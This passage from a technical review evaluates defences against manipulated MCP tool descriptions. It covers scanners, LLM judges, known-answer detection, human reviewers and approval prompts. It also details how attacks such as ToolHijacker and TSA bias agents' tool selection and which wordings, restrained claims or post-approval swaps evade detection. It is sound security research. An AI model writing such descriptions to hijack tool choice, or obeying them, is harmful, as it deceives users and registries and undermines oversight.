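The simplest scanners compare a description with a list of patterns, such as fixed phrases, tags or templates that match similar strings. Cisco's open-source MCP scanner comes with ten sets of patterns for threats such as tool poisoning, prompt injection and credential theft. They are written in YARA, a pattern-matching language that malware analysts use. Pattern matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, and a reviewer can see which pattern matched. However, a description that gives the same instruction in different words may not match any pattern.

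A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to score malicious cases differently from harmless ones, so it can recognise wordings that appear on no list. It may also learn to rely on something unrelated to manipulation. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, trained and tested detectors on records of 4,047 agent sessions. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. After a switch to different agent software, one detector scored only 0.66, while the other three scored 0.84 or more. They traced the problem to a count of temporary files, which the first agent created in every session and the second often did not. A classifier for tool descriptions could similarly learn to rely on length, since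 ToolTweak's descriptions were typically much longer than honest ones.

The third kind of detector is a language model that reads the description and answers a question about it. It needs no labelled examples and handles rewording well, but its results depend on the question. The GAPMA detector flagged only 8.5% of ToolHijacker's descriptions, while the one Dai and colleagues adapted from a prompt-injection defence flagged 85%.

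A language model's verdict can also change from one run to the next. Dai and colleagues averaged 20 runs of their adapted detector, but a platform that ran its detector only once might pass a description that another run would reject. And the attacker writes the text that the model judges, so they can tune it until it passes.

Many products combine these methods. MCP-Guard, as Dai and colleagues describe it, has three stages:

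1. Keyword rules look for known signs of an attack.
2. A classifier, based on a language model called E5, gives the text a score for how likely it is to be malicious.
3. If the score is below a set threshold, a large language model inspects the text in more detail.

MCP-Shield adds an optional language-model judge to an earlier scanner from Invariant Labs, a security company.

Combining detection stages helps most when they miss different manipulated descriptions. Suppose that each of three stages misses half of the manipulated descriptions and flags 1% of the honest ones, and that a flag from any stage is enough to reject a tool. If their errors are independent, the three stages together miss 12.5% of manipulated descriptions and reject about 3% of honest ones. If all three miss the same half, the miss rate stays at 50%, and the extra stages can only add false alarms.

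The results for MCP-Guard and MCP-Shield look more like the second case. Both always caught the attention tag, but neither flagged more than about 6% of any other attack's descriptions. MCP-Shield missed all of ToolHijacker's descriptions even though Dai and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as its judge. Adding a language model to a scanner is evidently not enough if the model is used to check for something else.

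### Testing what a text does to a model

Known-answer detection ignores the wording and tests the effect of a text. The defender gives a language model a trivial task with a known answer, such as repeating a secret phrase while ignoring whatever follows, and then appends the suspect text. If the reply contains the phrase, the text passes. If the phrase is missing, the defender assumes that something in the text took control of the model. In symbols, with F for the model, i for the instruction, s for the secret phrase and x for the suspect text:

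flag x if s does not appear in F(i ⊕ x)

The symbol ⊕ means that one text follows the other. The reasoning is that a command strong enough to divert an agent from its task should divert the detector's model too.

ToolHijacker's descriptions did not divert the model used in known-answer detection. In the first version of the paper by Shi and colleagues, the method missed all 28 of the descriptions they had used to test the perplexity filters. It raised no false alarms on MetaTool's honest tools and about one on ToolBench's. The final version also reports that the method failed to identify the manipulated descriptions.

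Shi and colleagues explain that their descriptions contain no instructions unrelated to the task. A hidden command to send an email would compete with the detector's instruction to repeat a phrase, but an order to choose a certain weather tool probably would not, because it affects only the choice of tool and the detector's model has no tools to choose from.

DataSentinel, which Shi and colleagues added in the final version, refines the same test. It fine-tunes the detecting model to be especially easy to divert, so that even a weak injected command makes the model omit the secret phrase. During training, a simulated attacker keeps revising the commands to avoid detection, and the model keeps learning to react to the revised ones.

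DataSentinel caught some of ToolHijacker's token-level descriptions but missed most of them, much as the perplexity filters did. Its model is easier to divert and may react to weaker commands, but it isn't choosing between tools, so the directive has no choice to influence.

A defender could change the test to make the model choose between two equally good tools, one with the suspect description and one with a plain description. Counting how often the model picks each tool would measure the bias directly. But this test would not reliably identify manipulation, because an honest description with useful details could also make the model pick a tool more often.

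### Honest descriptions that read like commands

PromptLocate has the opposite problem. It checks whether a text contains instructions, or an intent, that would direct a language model to do something. This test is sensible for an email or a web page that an agent reads as data, where there is little reason to include instructions for the agent, but there is a reason to include them in a tool description.

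PromptLocate flagged every honest tool description in the test by Dai and colleagues, and they dropped it from their comparison. It flagged them because honest descriptions also contain phrases in the form of instructions. For example, the description of a tool for editing a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them, begins "Create multiple new relations" and adds that relations "should be in active voice". The first phrase describes what the tool does and the second describes how to use it, but both are worded as instructions.

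PromptLocate therefore reacts to any instruction, while known-answer detection reacts only to instructions that displace another task. A directive to choose a particular tool is an instruction, but it doesn't displace another task, because the agent has to choose a tool anyway. The directive tries to make it choose the attacker's. It would be more useful for a detector to check whether the text tells the model to prefer this tool over others.

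Dai and colleagues' adapted detector seems to come closer to that question, since it caught many of ToolHijacker's directives. They report no false alarm rate for it, but it flagged almost none of the descriptions from GAPMA, AMA and TSA, all of which are rewritten versions of honest ones. A detector that often flagged ordinary tool descriptions would probably have flagged more of these, so this detector's false alarm rate may be low, at least on tools like those in the test.

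Honest descriptions that guide the choice of tool would be harder to classify. A developer who publishes two search tools on one server may have to tell the agent which one to use for recent news. A detector would then have to distinguish advice on when to use a tool from an order to use it in every case, and the difference may be a matter of degree.

Detectors for other parts of an agent system have the same kind of mismatch. King and colleagues tried the default rules of Falco, a program that monitors Linux computers for suspicious activity. Those rules were meant for servers, where opening a command shell or creating a hidden temporary file is unusual. The coding agent in the study did both as part of its normal work, and at least one rule fired in every session, malicious or not.

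### Cisco's scanner on tampered servers

King and colleagues also tested Cisco's MCP scanner on a set of servers that included harmless cases. They modified 31 real third-party MCP servers by hand to imitate compromised software packages. An agent then worked with original and modified servers in isolated containers, while the researchers recorded the list of tools each server advertised. They ran the scanner on the names, descriptions and input schemas in those lists. It ran offline, with all ten rule sets but without its optional language-model analysis.

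The comparison covers 1,871 sessions, and a modified server carried out its attack in 731 of them. The scanner flagged 15.9% of those 731 sessions and 16.3% of the other 1,140. That makes 116 correct flags and about 186 false alarms, so attacks accounted for 38% of flagged sessions, compared with 39% of all sessions. A platform would have caught about as many attacks by flagging the same number of sessions at random.

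The scanner often had nothing to find, so the result is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Of the 82 malicious modifications, 52 changed only the server's code and left the advertised tools unchanged. If the sessions were spread evenly over the modifications, even a perfect scanner of descriptions would have caught only about 37% of the attacks. The unchanged tool lists also help explain why the two rates are so similar, since a rule that fires on an unchanged description is scored as a correct flag when the code is malicious and as a false alarm when it is not.

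The false alarm rate of 16.3% may overstate how often the scanner's rules flag honest text. The 1,140 sessions include some in which a modified tool was present but the attack never took effect. If the scanner correctly flagged a tampered description in one of these, the study counted it as a false alarm. Many sessions also used the same server, so the number of different texts behind these rates is much smaller than 1,871.

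These attacks also had goals other than winning selection, mostly stealing credentials, running commands, wasting resources or tampering with records. The finding most relevant to selection attacks concerns the modifications that did change a description. According to King and colleagues, the scanner's rule for coercive wording matches only certain fixed phrases, and their own descriptions contained similar orders in different words. The same weakness would explain why rule-based scanners pass ToolHijacker's directives.

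One category in the study, preference manipulation, is closer to the attacks discussed here, but it has only 29 malicious sessions. King and colleagues tested ten detectors, including classifiers and language-model judges, showing them only the user's request, the advertised tools and the agent's transcript from each session. The detectors' average AUROC was 0.69 on preference manipulation, compared with 0.97 on the easiest category. They did better than chance on preference manipulation but would have missed many attacks or raised many false alarms at any threshold.

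### Twenty-two tools that no scanner flagged

A second study, *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), tested scanners on an attack meant to run up a company's bills. The attacker is a customer of a business software service that uses AI agents. They supply a tool that truthfully reports whether a background job has finished, along with a request that makes the agent wait for it. The agent keeps checking long after the useful work is done, and the company pays for every step.

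Yu and colleagues put 22 of these tools through nine detectors.

| Detector | Tools flagged, of 22 |
|---|---|
| Cisco's YARA rules | 0 |
| Lasso's pattern rules | 0 |
| MCPInspect | 0 |
| MCP-Shield | 0 |
| Language-model tool review | 0 |
| Connor, which examines a tool's behaviour | 1 |
| DCI, which compares description and code | 3 |
| Repeat-cue check | 0 |
| No-fixed-point check | 6 |

They class the first five as industrial scanners and the other four as research detectors. With 22 tools, the zeros leave some room for doubt, because a scanner that caught one in eight such tools on average would still miss all 22 about 5% of the time.

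The zero for the language-model review is also unsurprising, because the researchers only selected tools for an attack if their descriptions and code had already passed a language model's review. An attacker could screen tools the same way, so the test is realistic, but it provides little evidence of how the reviewer would handle attacks that weren't designed to pass its review.

Connor and a review of the source code did reject every tool that Yu and colleagues tested from two earlier attacks of the same kind, though they tested only two tools per attack. The OverServe tools were harder to fault because they did what their descriptions said. They reported the true status of the job and contained no direct instruction to call them again. The harm came from combining a tool and a request that were each acceptable on their own.

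Scanners can also miss biased tool selection, because they usually read one description at a time and the bias appears only when an agent compares that description with others. A description that makes no false claims and gives no orders can still be chosen most of the time over plainly described alternatives, and a scanner that never sees those alternatives cannot measure the advantage.

In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) mapped academic and industry defences onto six layers of the MCP system, from the language model to the registry, and found a similar imbalance. Protection was concentrated on individual tools. Gaps persisted in the network connection, the supply chain through which tools reach users, and the host application that coordinates the tools.

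### What false alarms cost a registry

Suppose a registry has 10,000 tools, 10 of which have manipulated descriptions. Its scanner catches 90% of the manipulated descriptions and flags 1% of the rest, which would be an impressive result by the standards of these studies. The scanner would flag 9 manipulated tools and about 100 of the other 9,990, so only about 8% of the flagged tools would be manipulated.

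The general formula for the share of flags that are correct is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of tools that are manipulated, r is the share of those that the scanner catches and f is the false alarm rate. In the example, π is 0.001, r is 0.9 and f is 0.01.

Catching more attacks would barely change the share of flags that are correct. A scanner that caught all 10 manipulated descriptions would still produce about 100 false alarms, so 9% of its flags would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms, and almost half of the flags would be correct. At the original rates, the share would also be about half if 100 of the 10,000 tools were manipulated. A scanner's usefulness therefore depends on how common manipulation is, which a registry can't know in advance.

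The next table applies the measured rates to the same registry, and the results are much worse than in the example. The table does not rank the detectors, because the studies used different attacks, and King and colleagues counted sessions instead of descriptions.

| Detector | Caught | False alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 |
| Cisco's rules (King and colleagues) | 15.9% | 16.3% | 1 or 2 | 1,630 |
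| Language-model judge (King and colleagues) | 73.2% | 7.3% | 7 | 730 |
| Known-answer detection (Shi and colleagues) | 0% | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |

The judge in the third row is Qwen3-80B, an open model that read a summary of the whole session, including what the software did on the computer. It therefore had far more information than a registry that has only a description.

Demanding stronger evidence before raising a flag may not work with a language-model judge. When King and colleagues required a false alarm rate of no more than 5%, the share of attacks that Qwen3-80B caught fell from 73.2% to 0.7%. The model had given many sessions the same confidence score, so no threshold could separate them. Three trained detectors, which gave more finely graded scores, still caught over 90% of attacks under the same limit. A platform considering a language model as a scanner should check how many distinct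 scores the model produces.

A second check can reduce false alarms. If it clears 95% of the honest tools that the first scanner flagged and still flags 90% of the manipulated ones, about 8 manipulated tools and 5 honest ones remain flagged in the example registry. This assumes that the second check does not tend to flag the same honest tools as the first, as it would if both reacted to instruction-like wording.

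The burden of false alarms also depends on what the registry does with flagged tools. Rejecting them automatically would punish about 100 honest developers to stop 9 attackers. Sending them to a reviewer is fairer, and reading 109 descriptions once is manageable. But King and colleagues cite a directory that listed more than 20,000 MCP servers by mid-2026, many of which offer several tools, and developers can change a description at any time. Reviewers would have to keep reading, and more than nine in ten of the descriptions they saw would come from honest developers.

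## Do human reviewers notice manipulated descriptions?

Human review of flagged tool descriptions works only if people recognise manipulation when they read it. Two research teams have tested this on descriptions written to bias tool selection, and their results for the ToolHijacker attack appear to conflict. In one study, six people searching long lists of tools missed most of ToolHijacker's descriptions. In the other, twenty people compared its descriptions with five alternative versions of the same text and ranked them among the most suspicious.

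### Searching a long list

Shi and colleagues planted seven ToolHijacker descriptions in lists of 200, 400 and 600 tools from ToolBench and asked six participants to classify each tool as malicious or benign. They tested both versions of the attack on each list length. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| List and attack | Manipulated tools found | Honest tools wrongly flagged |
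|---|---|---|
| 200 tools, sentence-level | 1 of 7 | 24 of 193 (12.44%) |
| 200 tools, token-level | 1 of 7 | 15 of 193 (7.77%) |
| 400 tools, sentence-level | 1 of 7 | 22 of 393 (5.60%) |
| 400 tools, token-level | 0 of 7 | 38 of 393 (9.67%) |
| 600 tools, sentence-level | 1 of 7 | 109 of 593 (18.38%) |
| 600 tools, token-level | 2 of 7 | 180 of 593 (30.35%) |

Altogether, participants flagged 6 of the 42 manipulated descriptions (14%) and 388 of the 2,358 honest ones (16%). Flagging the same number of tools in each list at random would also have caught about six manipulated ones. A registry that removed every flagged tool would have removed about 65 honest tools for every manipulated one.

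False alarm rates were highest on the longest lists, which could be due to fatigue or to differences between participants. Every percentage corresponds to a whole number of tools, as it would if a single person had judged each list. If so, the 30.35% rate may reflect one very wary participant.

Whoever flagged 180 honest tools was probably not looking specifically for orders to choose the tool, since honest descriptions should rarely contain them. A reviewer trained to look for such orders might do much better, but the study didn't test that.

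### Ranking six versions of one description

Dai and colleagues recruited 20 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants. They sampled 20 tools from their own collection and prepared six descriptions of each, one honest and five manipulated. Five people ranked each set from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6), which makes 100 rankings.

| Description | Average rank |
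|---|---|
| Attention tag | 2.57 |
| ToolHijacker | 2.68 |
| AMA | 3.81 |
| GAPMA | 3.90 |
| TSA | 4.00 |
| Honest | 4.03 |

If participants had ranked at random, every average would be close to 3.5. A Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ more than chance would explain, gave p = 0.009. After correction for multiple comparisons, participants ranked only two manipulations, the tag (p = 0.031) and ToolHijacker (p = 0.019), as significantly more suspicious than the honest text.

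Participants did not always rank even these two as the most suspicious. If they had, the two would have had an average rank of 1.5 and the other four descriptions 4.5. The actual averages imply that, when one of the two is compared with one of the other four, participants ranked the wrong one as more suspicious about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why the two studies disagree about ToolHijacker

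Participants in the ranking study saw six descriptions of the same tool, so they could ignore what the tool did and look for differences in wording. A sentence ordering an agent to choose the tool is easy to spot when the other versions have nothing like it. In a list of 600 tools, each description covers a different tool, so a reader has no honest version to compare it with.

The tasks also differed in the share of descriptions that were manipulated, which was five in six in the ranking study and between 1.2% and 3.5% in the lists. Ranking also doesn't require reviewers to decide whether a description is suspicious enough to report. A reviewer could find ToolHijacker's version of a description slightly odder than the honest one without reporting either.

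Dai and colleagues also generated their own ToolHijacker descriptions for a different set of tools, so differences in wording may explain some of the disagreement. But the difference in tasks is large enough to explain most of it, and the list is closer to a registry reviewer's job. A registry could make that job easier by showing each new description next to those of existing tools that do the same thing.

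### Could people really not tell TSA's text from honest text?

Dai and colleagues conclude that people "could not distinguish" TSA's descriptions from legitimate ones. The average ranks differ by only 0.03, and the corrected p-value is 1.00. But a high p-value means only that the data give no good evidence of a difference, either because there is none or because the study is too small to detect it. AMA's and GAPMA's descriptions did not differ significantly from legitimate descriptions either.

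To show that two kinds of text are equally suspicious, researchers normally decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then test whether the true difference is smaller. Dai and colleagues report no such equivalence test. A rough calculation puts the 95% margin of error on the difference between two average ranks at about half a rank either way, assuming all 100 rankings were independent and close to random.

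A small average difference in rank could hide some readers who notice the manipulation. If one reader in eight recognized TSA's text as manipulated and ranked it four places more suspicious than the honest version, while the other seven had no preference, the average difference would be half a rank, which this study could easily miss.

The true margin of error is probably wider, because each person ranked about five sets, so the rankings are not independent. With these averages, 100 independent rankings would have given a Friedman statistic of about 66. The paper reports 15.35, so the test apparently used around 20 averaged results, which also suggests a wider margin. The study is still good evidence that TSA's text is less conspicuous than a directive, since ToolHijacker's average rank was 1.35 away from the honest description's.

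A ranking also can't show how many people would approve a tool, because readers must order the six descriptions even if they would accept or reject all of them. The tag and ToolHijacker may also have drawn attention away from subtler differences, since anyone looking for something suspicious could find it there. Asking people to approve or reject one description at a time would give a miss rate and a false alarm rate.

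### Choosing from a catalogue

In a third study, people chose tools more as they would in practice, although the attacks were meant to cause harm after installation rather than to get the tools selected. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) built an imitation MCP catalogue for *Beyond the Protocol* with 13 servers, four of them malicious. They asked 20 people, 18 of whom had some familiarity with MCP, to pick servers for a travel-planning agent. Fifteen of the 20 chose at least one malicious server.

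That result is less alarming than it sounds, because someone who picked three servers at random would include a malicious one 71% of the time, and participants picked 3.15 on average. It shows that participants did little to avoid the malicious servers, but not that those servers attracted them. One participant said they paid more attention to what the servers did.

The researchers then told participants that four of the servers were malicious and asked them to identify the four. Eight people found none, and only one found them all. Together, the participants made 23 correct identifications out of a possible 80, although 14 participants had examined the source code as well as the descriptions. If everyone had named four servers at random, about 25 identifications would have been correct, though some participants may have named fewer than four.

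Security experience seems to have helped. The six participants with a security role found an average of 2.2 malicious servers, compared with 0.7 for the other 14. Six people are too few to estimate how well a professional reviewer would do, but the gap is a reason not to assume that experts are as easy to fool as Prolific participants.

A catalogue may have no human reviewer. Song and colleagues submitted a server to three real platforms and disclosed in its documentation that it simulated malicious behaviour. All three listed it, and one labelled it safe to use.

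### At the approval prompt

After installation, a user may get another chance to notice a manipulated description when the agent asks permission to call the tool. Dai and colleagues give an example from Cline, in which the permission prompt for a news server's tool shows a description with a directive after the ordinary summary. They argue that users could notice the directive, but they did not test this.

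The prompt gives the user little help in judging the agent's choice. Someone who asked for the news sees a news tool with a relevant description, but not the other tools the agent passed over. An attentive reader would notice the bias if the description contained a directive, but would not notice it in TSA's text, which contains no directive and describes a tool that appears to do what the user asked.

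Users can't check every claim in a description either. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, notes that a tool can call itself "official" or "secure" with no mechanism to verify the claim. If an attacker copies an honest tool's name, description and input schema exactly, it is almost impossible for a user or a model to tell the two tools apart. The copy contains no suspicious wording for a reviewer to notice, although it also gives the model no reason to prefer the attacker's tool.

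Many applications run tools without asking for the user's approval. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. Of the 1,714 whose approval behavior Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi could classify, 37.2% waited for a user's approval before running a tool. These figures don't show what share of users see prompts, because they count applications rather than users, and nearly a third of the applications were developer tools or infrastructure.

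The MCP specification tells applications to obtain consent before they call a tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) notes that the specification also acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce this. Where prompts exist, they often offer "Allow Once" and "Always Allow". After a user picks "Always Allow", the application stops asking about that tool, so the user no longer gets a prompt in which to read its description.

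### How carefully people read prompts

Even developers who carefully check the code an agent writes often approve some of its actions with less scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

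Surveyed developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved agents' actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavier use of agents could explain both their awareness and their less careful review. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, so its percentages may not hold for developers in general.

In interviews by Song and colleagues, nine of the 20 participants likewise admitted that they stopped examining dialogs and permission requests in detail after first using an application, and five habitually turned on automatic approval. One of the nine was the only participant who had found all four malicious servers, so even someone who can recognise a malicious server may not read the prompt.

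*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that frequent approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than trust in the agent. Users may keep watching an agent even after turning on automatic approval. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Users might interrupt visibly bad behaviour, but they are less likely to stop a tool that returns the right answer.

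Prompts can also leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some cases in both groups. For example, a prompt might show the command that runs a script but not what the script does. The sample includes only cases of damage, so it doesn't measure how often prompts prevent damage.

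Given this evidence, users are unlikely to read each description as closely as the participants in the ranking study, who were paid to look for something suspicious. The evidence does not measure how often users would approve a description written to bias tool selection.

### What the user approved and what the model reads

Even a careful reader can judge only the text on the screen, and the model may receive more. Shen and colleagues note that a tool's input schema can contain a separate free-text description of each input, which the model also reads. A prompt that shows the user only the main description leaves these out. Their list of threats also includes approval dialogs that give users too little context to decide well.

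This gap matters for AMA, which also alters a tool's name and input schema. Participants in the ranking study judged only descriptions, so AMA's average rank doesn't measure how suspicious those other changes would look. Stealth tests with human participants should show them what a real application would display, and registry reviewers should see everything the model receives.

A tool description can also change after someone has approved it. Shen and colleagues point out that MCP gives applications no way to verify that a description is still the one the user authorised. An attacker could therefore show reviewers an honest description and later replace it with a more forceful one.

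Applications could detect such a change by keeping a copy of the approved text and comparing it with the current version. Without this check, an "Always Allow" permission can stay in force when the wording changes, and even a user who sees a new prompt would have to remember the old description to notice the difference. In the study by Song and colleagues, this was the hardest of the four attacks to recognise. After the researchers revealed which servers were malicious, only one participant correctly explained how it worked.

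## Do stealth constraints cost the attacker success?

An attacker who expects a filter, a scanner or a human reviewer has to avoid some wordings in the tool description. The best evidence of how much this reduces the attack's success comes from changing one constraint within a single attack and measuring success again. Researchers have done this, or come close, for fluency, directives, length and the amount of searching.

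### Removing the fluency requirement

The cleanest test uses the token-by-token version of ToolHijacker. Shi and colleagues tune its directive by minimising a loss, a number that falls as the text gets closer to what the attacker wants:

L(S) = L_answer(S) + α · L_name(S) + β · L_fluency(S)

Here S is the directive. The first term is low when the surrogate model is likely to give the full answer that picks the attacker's tool, and the second is low when it is likely to produce the tool's name. The third is the average negative log-probability of the directive's tokens, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. α and β weight the second and third terms. The search replaces tokens to reduce the total loss over the practice requests.

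The researchers then repeated the search with one term missing each time.

| Terms in the loss | Shortlisted | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 100% | 95% |
| Without the answer term | 100% | 54% |
| Without the name term | 100% | 56% |
| Without the fluency term | 100% | 5% |

Dropping the fluency term reduced the attack's success more than dropping either of the terms that reward selection, making the last row by far the lowest. If requiring fluency made the attack less successful, that row should be the highest. Removing the term rules out no text, so the search could still have returned the fluent description that scored 95%, but it returned one that scored much lower.

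Shi and colleagues explain that without the fluency term, the directive becomes unnatural or nonsensical, so the target model is more likely to treat it as anomalous. That is plausible, but the test can't rule out other explanations. For example, without the term, the search may have found a string that works on the surrogate, Llama-3-8B, but not on GPT-4o. Testing the same string on Llama-3-8B would help settle this, but the researchers report only the result for GPT-4o.

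It may also be that GPT-4o did not detect anything odd, and the nonsense just gave it no reason to choose the tool. When the researchers deleted the directive, GPT-4o chose the tool for none of the requests, so the nonsense did slightly better than no directive. This comparison gives no evidence that nonsense deters the model, but it could not have shown such an effect, because the rate without a directive was already 0%.

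Including the fluency term affected success much more than how heavily it was weighted. Success stayed at about 95% or higher as the researchers increased the weight tenfold, and it fell only at higher weights. Within that range, an attacker could weight fluency more heavily without measurably reducing success. Whether this would make the attack stealthier is unclear, because the researchers report neither the perplexity nor the detection rate of the text at each weight. The main experiments used a weight at the low end of the range, and perplexity filters already missed most of the resulting descriptions.

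All these figures come from one task in the MetaTool library and one target model. Each rate covers 100 phrasings of the task but seems to rest on a single tool description, so an unlucky search could have produced the 5%. The 95% is better supported, since the full version of the token-level attack averaged 92.2% on GPT-4o over ten MetaTool tasks and 83.9% over ten ToolBench tasks. There is no such average for the version without the fluency term.

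The two versions of ToolHijacker allow a rougher comparison. The sentence-level version produces text that reads more naturally than the token-level version's. Averaged over eight target models, it succeeded for 94.3% of requests on MetaTool and 85.9% on ToolBench, compared with 94.5% and 88.0% for the token-level version. The versions also use different surrogates, so readability may not explain these small gaps.

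Requiring fluent text greatly weakened the chatbot attack that Jain and colleagues tested. The requirement limits ToolHijacker's search less, because its message, that the agent should choose this tool, is easy to put in ordinary English.

### Does the attack need a directive?

ToolHijacker seems to depend on its directive. Deleting it cut the attack's success from 99% to 5% for the sentence-level version and from 95% to zero for the token-level version, although the functional text was still shortlisted every time. A platform that deleted every directive would appear to stop the attack almost completely.

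But Shi and colleagues designed the functional text to get the tool retrieved, not to get it selected. They had a language model write the text to cover the practice requests, and in the token-level version they then adjusted it to maximize its similarity score with those requests. Neither step used the surrogate's choice of tool.

The functional text also did worse than an average honest description would. The library contained five suitable tools for this task, so a shortlist of five that included the attacker's tool had room for at most four equally suitable rivals. A model with no preference would then pick the attacker's tool at least 20% of the time. GPT-4o picked it 5% and 0% of the time, so it was favouring the honest tools. An attacker who was not allowed to use a directive would have good reason to improve this text, and the test doesn't show how much that would raise the success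 rate.

The token-level directive was also not enough by itself. It succeeded only 16% of the time, possibly because the search had tuned it with the functional text in front of it. The test shows that this description needs both parts. To show that strong descriptions in general need a directive, researchers would have to ban directives, tune the rest of the text on the surrogate's choices and measure how far the success rate fell.

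### The cost of leaving the directive out

Faghih and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that comes closer to answering this. They added a fixed sentence to an otherwise unchanged description, so only the wording of that sentence differed between conditions. Besides the superlative alone and the superlative with a directive, they tested a directive without praise, a directive with a modest claim that the tool suits the task, and a superlative with a claim that people widely recommend the tool.

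| Added sentence | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| Directive only | 71.5% / 23.6% | 49.8% / 25.4% |
| Modest claim and directive | 75.2% / 17.4% | 61.4% / 14.7% |
| Superlative only | 79.5% / 18.0% | 58.1% / 18.2% |
| Superlative and recommendation | 79.5% / 17.6% | 65.3% / 10.7% |
| Superlative and directive | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |

On both models, the bare directive was the weakest of the assertive sentences tested. The superlative with a recommendation, which contains no directive, did about as well as the superlative with a directive. The difference on Qwen2.5-7B was 1.6 percentage points, or about 8 of 516 tests. On GPT-4.1, the version without the directive was slightly ahead.

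With GPT-4.1, the directive again mainly reduced the rival tool's share of calls, from 17.6% with the recommendation to 10.5% with the directive. An attacker paid per call would earn about the same either way, but one who needs the agent to avoid the rival tool would have some reason to prefer the directive.

So in this setting, banning directives reduces the attacker's success only slightly, as long as superlatives are still allowed. The setting is easier for the attacker than ToolHijacker's, because there is no retrieval step and the model compares two tools that differ only in one sentence and a digit at the end of the name. A sentence that decides the choice between two otherwise identical tools might have less effect against four different ones.

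The text can also still be conspicuous without the directive. A reviewer could easily object to a description that calls its own tool the most effective and widely recommended, though Faghih and colleagues did not test whether people or detectors would flag it. Their figures show that a scanner that looks only for commands addressed to the agent would leave the attacker an almost equally strong alternative.

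### The cost of leaving out the praise as well

A stricter limit would ban superlatives too. The attacker could still claim that someone maintains the tool, name a well-known company that trusts it, state how many people use it or add a usage example. Faghih and colleagues compared such edits in 1,316 tests on each of ten models. The next table compares the assertive sentence, which contains a superlative and a directive, with the best single edit that contains neither. It shows how often each of four models correctly used the edited tool when the rival tool had the original description.

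| Model | Assertive sentence | Best restrained edit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.5% | 87.7% (maintenance claim) | None |
| o4-mini | 87.2% | 83.8% (maintenance claim) | 3.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.5% | 68.5% (maintenance claim) | 15.0 points |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 65.1% | 50.0% (usage example) | 15.1 points |

Stealth constraints reduce the attacker's success by between 0 and 15 points, depending more on the model than on the wording. The maintenance claim that worked so well on the two OpenAI models had almost no effect on ToolACE-2-8B, which used the edited tool in 41.3% of tests and the original in 40.5%. The most effective edit on that model was a usage example, which an honest developer should add anyway.

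An attacker rarely knows which model an agent runs on, so they can't pick the best restrained edit for each one. An attacker who used the maintenance claim everywhere would average 61.8% across the ten models, 20 points below the 81.8% for the assertive sentence. Blunt wording helps most when the attacker doesn't know the target, because it works on every model.

The other restrained edits had smaller effects. Mentioning a well-known company or person raised the tool's use by 9% to 44% relative to the original on GPT-4.1, but by at most 6% on Qwen2.5-7B. Claiming popularity by citing the number of users or GitHub stars raised it by 11% to 29% on GPT-4.1 and made almost no difference on Qwen2.5-7B. Adding a translation of the description did not help on either model.

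o4-mini reacted very differently to one of these edits. It used a tool described as trusted by OpenAI in 76.0% of tests and the original in 8.8%. Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify a model's preferences among tools, but they present this only as a hypothesis. If they are right, restraint could cost attackers less on models that reason more, though one model is very little to go on.

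These are all fixed, untuned sentences. An attacker could use a search to combine restrained claims or fit them to the task, so the losses in the table are best read as an upper estimate of the success an attacker would lose by staying stealthy.

### A limit on length

Platforms can also limit the length of tool descriptions. OpenAI rejects those of more than 1,024 characters, or about 250 tokens, and one security guideline recommends warning users about any above 500 characters. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites both limits and reports how an existing attack performed under a length limit. The three researchers behind TSA also worked on this paper.

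The Climbing-the-Hill (CTH) attack uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach a language model to write malicious text in one go. When Dai and colleagues had the model write tool descriptions, their median length was 304 tokens, 40 times that of honest descriptions. The attack succeeded 81.2% of the time, but this fell to 31% when length was limited during generation.

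Unlike the other attacks compared here, this one succeeds only if the agent calls the attacker's tool and also fills in one of the tool's arguments, such as a file path or a payment recipient, with a value the attacker chose. The second requirement is probably harder, because the description has to override what the user asked for. Some of the shortened descriptions may have got the tool selected but failed to change the argument. The 50-point drop could therefore overstate how much shortening the description reduces success for an attacker who only wants the tool to be selected.

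The sample is also small. Success rates on this benchmark, MCP Security Bench, come in steps of one sixteenth, so the fall is probably from 13 of 16 cases to 5. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The paper also lists the same two success rates, 81.2% and 31.2%, for two versions of CTH on this benchmark, and mentions no length limit there. With so few cases, two results can easily coincide, but the match makes it harder to be sure that length accounts for the whole difference.

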